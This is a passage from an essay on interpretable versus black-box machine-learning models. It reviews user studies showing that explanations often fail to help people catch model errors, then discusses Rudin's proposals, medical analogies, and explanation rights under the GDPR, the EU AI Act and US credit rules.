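A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In a third, participants estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model, and the harmful effect of seeing the coefficients disappeared. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

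weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-input model and the opaque eight-input one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again corrected the model less if they saw the coefficients, by a little over a third of a standard deviation, but with the warning there was no significant difference. This fits the distraction explanation, though the warning also showed people where to look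 for the mistake.

The participants were laypeople using one kind of model on one task, so experts might do better. The researchers themselves had used the coefficients to find apartments that the model would misprice, so the readable model helped them look for faults even though it distracted participants who were estimating prices.

### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

Professionals can overlook faults too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a technology company a model that predicted from American census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six had an additive model with its curves, and five had SHAP scores for a collection of decision trees. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. In one, they changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, the average, which produced a spike in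 predicted income at that age.

On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Four noticed the spike, and another saw it but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. They showed some of them plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they found the explanations about as reasonable and were just as willing to deploy the model. Overall, about two thirds of participants rated the model as more ready for deployment than not.

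People who used the additive model answered questions about the plots more accurately than SHAP users, and with less mental effort. This favours intrinsic interpretability, but the two tools also drew different kinds of plot, so the difference in results may be due to the plots rather than the methods. Caruana, whose group built the additive pneumonia model, was on the research team.

### Explanations of wrong answers

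Explanations of image classifications can make wrong answers look right. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on 950 people recruited online. Grad-CAM draws a heat map after training. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image, so its heat map is part of its computation. ProtoPNet matches image patches to stored prototypes, and ProtoTree does the same in a series of yes-or-no steps.

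In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the correct species, with a 25 percent chance of guessing right. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to use the explanations. The last column of the table covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly.

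| Method | Right predictions accepted (%) | Wrong predictions accepted (%) | Correct species picked from four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. This doesn't prove that the explanations caused the trust, because every participant saw explanations. Kim and colleagues didn't include a group without them because, with species names also hidden, that group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The difference between the first two columns is more informative. With ProtoPNet, people accepted right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so the explanations carried some useful information. With Grad-CAM the difference was only 5 points, which could be chance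 with 50 participants per study.

Grad-CAM did best, however, when people could compare four explanations. But when the network was wrong, they picked the correct species only 26.4 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Neither the post-hoc method nor the networks designed to be understandable did best on both tasks.

The study also tested whether people's similarity ratings match the similarity scores of prototype networks. The correlation was only 0.06 for ProtoTree, and there was no significant relationship for ProtoPNet. *This Looks Like That* had included matches that made sense to people, but these ratings suggest that those examples were not typical.

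Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percent more accurate in a low-risk setting, or 10.9 percent in a high-risk one.

### Faults that nobody suspects

In the LIME experiment with wolves and huskies, many students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the user has no idea what is wrong.

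Researchers planted a cue, such as a text tag or a pattern of stripes, in the training images of one class. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85 percent of them to that class. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group of participants about possible misleading cues but not the other.

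Some participants saw heat maps from SmoothGrad. Others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept the user has chosen. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
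| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were both warned and shown TCAV tended to reject the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods work when the user doesn't know about the cue. The ratings are slightly more encouraging, since unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed model one point lower than the sound one. But they still gave it a 3, which would not have stopped anyone from deploying it. The medians are also noisy, since warned people who saw no explanations preferred the flawed model.

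A heat map can reveal a planted tag only if the user looks at an image that contains the tag, and TCAV can reveal it only if the user thinks to test for tags. The heat maps also tended to highlight the tag for networks that didn't rely on it, so a user who was worried about tags could reject a sound model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a way to score explanation methods. A high score would mean that a method's explanations contain evidence of a fault, but a person would still have to notice it.

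### Whether decisions improve

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations improve overall decisions made with AI advice, using three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

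Explanations can lead people to accept more of an AI's answers without making their decisions more accurate. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without explanations, a person accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. They get 72 + 12 = 84 questions right, because rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. With explanations, they accept 95 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones. They still get 76 + 8 = 84 right, but they now accept 12 wrong answers instead of 8. If the AI were wrong more often and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the explanations would make the person's decisions worse.

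Larger reviews also find that most of the benefit comes from the AI's advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments, some with explanations and some without. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In many cases, leaving the task to the more accurate of the two would therefore have worked better.

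*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) reports that people given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help, in a comparison covering 4,589 participants. They did only slightly better than people given the same kind of advice without explanations, in a comparison covering 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

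### Reading a language model's reasoning

A language model's written reasoning is easier to read than a heat map, so mistakes might be easier to catch. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested this with 400 moral scenarios that combined text and images. The researchers altered the model's reasoning by leaving something out, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail, and varied how confident it sounded. They measured whether people found the error, agreed with the verdict and trusted the model.

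People often overlooked flawed reasoning when they agreed with the verdict. The data scientist reacted similarly to the spike at 38. When a conclusion seems acceptable, readers have little reason to examine how the model reached it. The problem may be worse for moral questions than for programs or calculations, because people can't look up the right verdict but can check a program or calculation by running it.

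### Why a faithful explanation can still mislead

Unfaithful explanations can't account for most of these failures, because the regression coefficients, the additive curves and BagNet's heat maps all describe exactly how the model computes its output. When the model is wrong, a faithful explanation shows what led to the answer, but the reader still has to recognise that this was a bad reason. The participants in the bird study probably didn't know which features distinguish one species from another. They could judge plausibility, meaning whether the highlighted patch looked like a sensible part of a bird, but a network that confuses two similar species will often highlight such a part.

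Readers are no better able to notice an unfaithful explanation. The people who saw plots with rearranged input names could compare them only with their own beliefs about who earns a high income, and it is easy to think of a reason why being married or college-educated would be decisive. A more faithful explanation removes one source of error, but it doesn't give readers the knowledge they need to judge how the model makes its predictions.

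### Better displays, experts and checkable answers

Defenders of both approaches can reply that these experiments tested poor displays. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the bird study hid the prototype networks' activation values, grouped the prototypes by species in a way that many such networks don't, and asked for finer ratings than people can reliably give. The criticism is fair, but the study's designers simplified the display because ProtoTree's full tree of 511 decision points had overwhelmed participants in pilot tests. A display simple enough to read may therefore leave out what the network actually does.

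The apartment experiments suggest some easier improvements, such as warning people about unusual cases and asking for their own estimate before showing them the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also propose, but did not test, hiding a model's internals until someone asks to see them. For language models, *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a tool for finding errors in written reasoning. Its designers first surveyed nine experienced users, and eight said they sometimes or often reviewed such reasoning. The survey shows some demand for the tool, but it doesn't show whether the tool helps.

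Another reply is that explanations are meant for experts. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts made predictions and could hand any of them over to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability to do the task. This benefit is different from catching the AI's mistakes, and it came from a general explanation instead of one for each case. Experience with models may help too, since the more experienced data scientists in the survey were less easily fooled by the rearranged plots.

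Expertise can also come from practice with a particular system. Berger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that people and AI will work better together if people have the chance to learn. A doctor who finds out weeks later which predictions were right could learn when to distrust the model. A bail judge may never find out, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

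Explanations should help most when checking them is easier than doing the task. If a model classifies 8,633 as not prime and gives the factors 89 × 97, anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication, without knowing how the model reached it. A heat map over a bird's wing doesn't let a person check the model's answer this way. Most decisions about patients and loans fall in between, because a person can verify that a loan applicant is behind on payments but not that this justifies a refusal.

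## Which kind of understanding high-stakes decisions require

A loan applicant can check that the lender has the right figure for their arrears and still think the refusal was wrong. To argue against it, they have to know why the lender refused. One argument for using understandable models in such cases has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An institution that makes a serious decision about someone owes them the true reasons, in a form they can contest.
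2. Only an understandable model reliably supplies such reasons.
3. So institutions shouldn't use a black box for serious decisions where an equally accurate understandable model exists.

Rudin defends the conclusion, though she argues more from the harm that black boxes do than from what institutions owe people.

### What people might contest

The simplest objection to a decision is that the data are wrong. The three-rule list for Broward County predicts no arrest for a 22-year-old woman with one prior offence. If a clerk types 2 instead of 1, the list predicts an arrest, and anyone who has the list can see that the mistake changed the result. With COMPAS, she would have to find the mistake among more than 130 factors, and she still couldn't show that it mattered. Rudin reports that typing errors have sometimes decided bail outcomes. Critics call this procedurally unfair, because two identical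 people may get different decisions by chance.

A person may also object that the model left something out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves. Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to. Even a judge who knows can't easily tell how far to adjust a score without seeing what went into it. A list of the most influential factors doesn't help much, since it rarely mentions what the model ignores.

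Someone may also accept the data but think the rule is unjust, as a 19-year-old man with no record might. To argue this, he needs to know the rule. He can't learn how the model treats everyone else from scores that describe only his own case.

The second premise is most convincing for these last two objections, but it is too strong as a general claim, because a counterfactual can be exactly true of a black box. An applicant who learns that they would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt can point out the error if the lender has overstated their debt by that amount. Rudin replies that the smallest change may differ from person to person, and that a counterfactual doesn't help anyone combine the model's output with facts the model never received. A counterfactual also doesn't tell the applicant whether the lender's rule is defensible.

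### A ban or a duty to report

Companies have little reason to give up black boxes voluntarily. Rudin sees no clear way to make money from three rules that anyone could apply by hand. The company that designed a score also loses nothing if someone mistypes an answer and a prisoner serves years too long. Rudin compares this situation to that of the credit rating agencies that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. During the 2018 California wildfires, BreezoMeter's secret model rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars, and she doubts that the public will ever learn why.

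Rudin's stronger proposal is to ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. Selling a black box in such cases could count as false advertising. Since the ban would make secret models less profitable, she suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public. She expects the ban to rule out commercial models of reoffending and possibly credit scores, but warns that if it applied too broadly, companies might stop developing systems that benefit society.

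Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether any extra accuracy justifies using the black box, and developers would at least have to try the alternatives.

How the ban applies depends on what counts as the same performance. Suppose a black box and a readable model each get about 800 of 1,000 test cases right. In 55 cases only the black box is right, and in 45 only the readable model is. The black box leads by one percentage point, but if the models were equally good, chance would put one of them at least this far ahead more than a third of the time. A regulator would have to decide how large and how certain a lead must be to justify a black box, and one point may matter more in cancer screening than in lending.

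Someone also has to look for the readable model. A company that sells a black box has little reason to find one, and it can't prove that none exists. The reporting duty avoids a fixed threshold, but a company could test the readable models carelessly. Rudin expects fear of criticism to prevent this, but that fear will probably be effective only if outsiders can run their own comparison on the same data.

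Companies also defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a model they could read. Rudin answers that a score people can game was probably badly designed, since whatever improves a credit score should also make someone a better risk. Her argument holds for inputs that cause the outcome. But models also use inputs that only correlate with it, like the blood-pressure drugs in PREDICT, and people could change some of those without changing their risk, so publishing such a model might make it less accurate.

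### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine seems to be a counterexample to the demand for reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Doctors use both because experience has shown that they help.

Relying on theory has sometimes gone badly wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that this was false. In a trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more lung cancer and died more often than those who didn't.

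If good trials can justify a drug that nobody understands, perhaps they can justify a black-box model too. Hospitals would test the model against current practice on the kind of patient and task it is meant for, and use it only for those. By this argument, a preference for readable models can harm patients. If a black box finds 90 of 100 cancers and a readable model finds 85, choosing the readable model means missing five more cancers, so its defenders have to show what patients gain in return.

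The asthma rule predicted correctly for patients who got the usual care, and was dangerous only if used to decide who should get it. Reading the model doesn't prevent this misuse, and may encourage it if people mistake a coefficient for a cause.

This is right about the prediction, but the group in the pneumonia study realised it shouldn't use the model for admissions because someone had read a rule. A trial of the neural network might have revealed the same problem, but only if enough asthmatics had taken part and some had died after the hospital sent them home.

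Parole decisions also differ from drugs because a prisoner can't refuse a risk score, whereas a patient can refuse aspirin. A doctor usually wants what the patient wants, but a lender's interests may conflict with an applicant's. When someone says that their own data are wrong, evidence that the score is accurate on average doesn't show whether they are right. The comparison with drugs is therefore much more convincing for reading x-rays than for setting bail.

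Even in medicine, the comparison doesn't refute Rudin's position, because she wants to ban black boxes only where a readable model performs equally well. The two positions conflict when the readable model is less accurate. Such a model could still lead to better treatment if doctors were better at judging when to follow it than when to follow a black box, but the experiments with apartments and bird photographs give little reason to expect this.

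Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, think that doctors would have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with AI systems that had become more reliable than they are, and that these systems will often be black boxes. This opacity matters most when the best treatment depends on what the patient values. If a system recommends surgery and nobody knows how it weighed a longer life against more pain, the patient can't tell whether the recommendation suits them. A hospital could avoid some of this problem by using the system only to predict the results of each treatment and leaving the choice to the patient and doctor.

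### Other ways to reach the same ends

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability is often a poor way to achieve the goals it is meant to serve. One such goal is preventing discrimination. An auditor doesn't need a readable model to find out whether a lender's model treats women worse than men. The auditor can compare refusal rates, or change the recorded sex on thousands of applications and see which decisions change. Reading a model can even be misleading, as it was with the race curve in the additive network trained on the Broward County data.

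But an auditor has to suspect a fault before testing for it. Rudin mentions a chest x-ray network that had learned to rely on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of equipment. She says the problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even an explained one. Yet the researchers did notice it in a black box. The example is a reason to look for unexpected patterns, but it doesn't show that only a readable model will reveal them.

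The first premise gives a better reply to Krishnan. If institutions owe people reasons, then giving them is part of treating people properly, whether or not it makes decisions more accurate. But the obligation is only to give reasons, so an institution could meet it while using a black box if it could reliably work out the true reason for each decision and state it clearly.

### Explanation as a conversation

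Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on a 2017 review by Miller to describe how people explain things to one another. Miller found that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. People also expect one or two relevant causes, not the complete list, and they ask follow-up questions.

"Why did you refuse me?" can therefore mean several things. The applicant may want to know why the lender didn't approve the loan, why it didn't offer a smaller one, or why it approved their brother but not them. Suppose the applicant earns £30,000 and has arrears, while the brother earns £28,000 and has none. Income may have counted heavily against the applicant, but it can't explain why the lender approved only the brother, who earns less.

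A page of coefficients doesn't answer any of these questions directly, so a readable model alone doesn't give people what they want. The lender can also calculate such contrasts from a black box. Several contrasts may be true at once, and the lender chooses which to mention. It might tell an applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision, and leave out that a different postcode would have too. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that explainers can use this freedom to discourage people from contesting a decision.

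They want explanations to help people argue about whether the decision was justified, which is why follow-up questions matter. They also call for work on what records a system must keep so that people can later contest its decisions, and say that anyone who explains a model by an approximation should disclose the approximation's limits. With a published, readable model, the applicant or a lawyer could work out the answers that the lender left out. With a black box, they could do this only if the lender let them query it. Contrastive explanations therefore work better alongside readable models than in place of them.

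### What the law asks for

The main European rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the newer AI Act. In the United States, lenders must send an *adverse-action notice* to people whose applications they refuse. None of these rules requires an understandable model, but they differ in what they require instead.

| Rule | A faithful account of the model? | A reason the person can use? |
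|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not in its own text | Only indirectly, through the right to contest |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes, but not a complete one | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Implied, but the text sets no standard | Yes |
| US adverse-action notice | Only about which factors mattered | Partly |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court interpreted the article broadly. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score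 can itself be an automated decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it.

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether the GDPR required explanations to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

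### The customer and the ten-euro contract

The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the firm sent her a score that indicated very good credit and said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the firm should disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the firm should list the scores it had calculated the same way in the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check this information.

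The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely convincing. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, and the judges said that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement. A lender can't just send out the coefficients of a readable model if they would mean nothing to the applicant, or use a model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining.

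The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can compute from a black box. The judges therefore accepted the first premise, at least for automated decisions, but not the second.

The firm had claimed that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their personal data when that would reveal a trade secret, and the judges held that this general exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This helps with one weakness of the ruling, since customers usually can't check whether a short explanation is true. An authority with access to the model could check, though only in cases that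 reach it.

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes them as still under negotiation, and the law firm Freshfields expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR provisions cover decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also applies when a person decides on the basis of an AI system's output. It covers most of the uses that the Act's Annex III lists as high-risk, including employment, education and credit assessment. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

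A false explanation would hardly be meaningful, but the article doesn't specify how closely an explanation must match the model's computation. A bank might try to satisfy the article by saying that a loan officer saw a low score, could have overruled it, and refused the loan because of the applicant's debts. That explanation describes the score's role in the decision but not how the model produced the score.

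This right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, under the wording of the amended EU AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists as in force, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many duties for the Annex III uses from that date to 2 December 2027. But the amended Act's *Article 113* postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the right is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

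Lenders may not yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender might argue that it has no high-risk system in the legal sense until December 2027. The opposing argument is that Annex III already lists which uses are high-risk.

### A refusal letter in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell them they may ask for those reasons. Saying that the applicant didn't reach the required score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. An explanation from a surrogate that named race or postcode when the lender's model used neither would not meet this standard.

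However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can simply list "length of residence". As with the attribution scores in the earlier loan example, applicants can't tell from a notice listing arrears and low income whether paying off the arrears would be enough. The kind of answer that the European judges suggested would include that information.

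The commentary also lets lenders choose how to pick the main reasons from a credit score. They can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for payment history and 5 for length of residence. People who just passed average 25 and 12, so the applicant falls furthest behind on payment history. All applicants together average 18 and 16, so the larger gap is in length of residence. As with feature attributions, the result depends on the baseline, so a lender that gave only one reason could name either factor.
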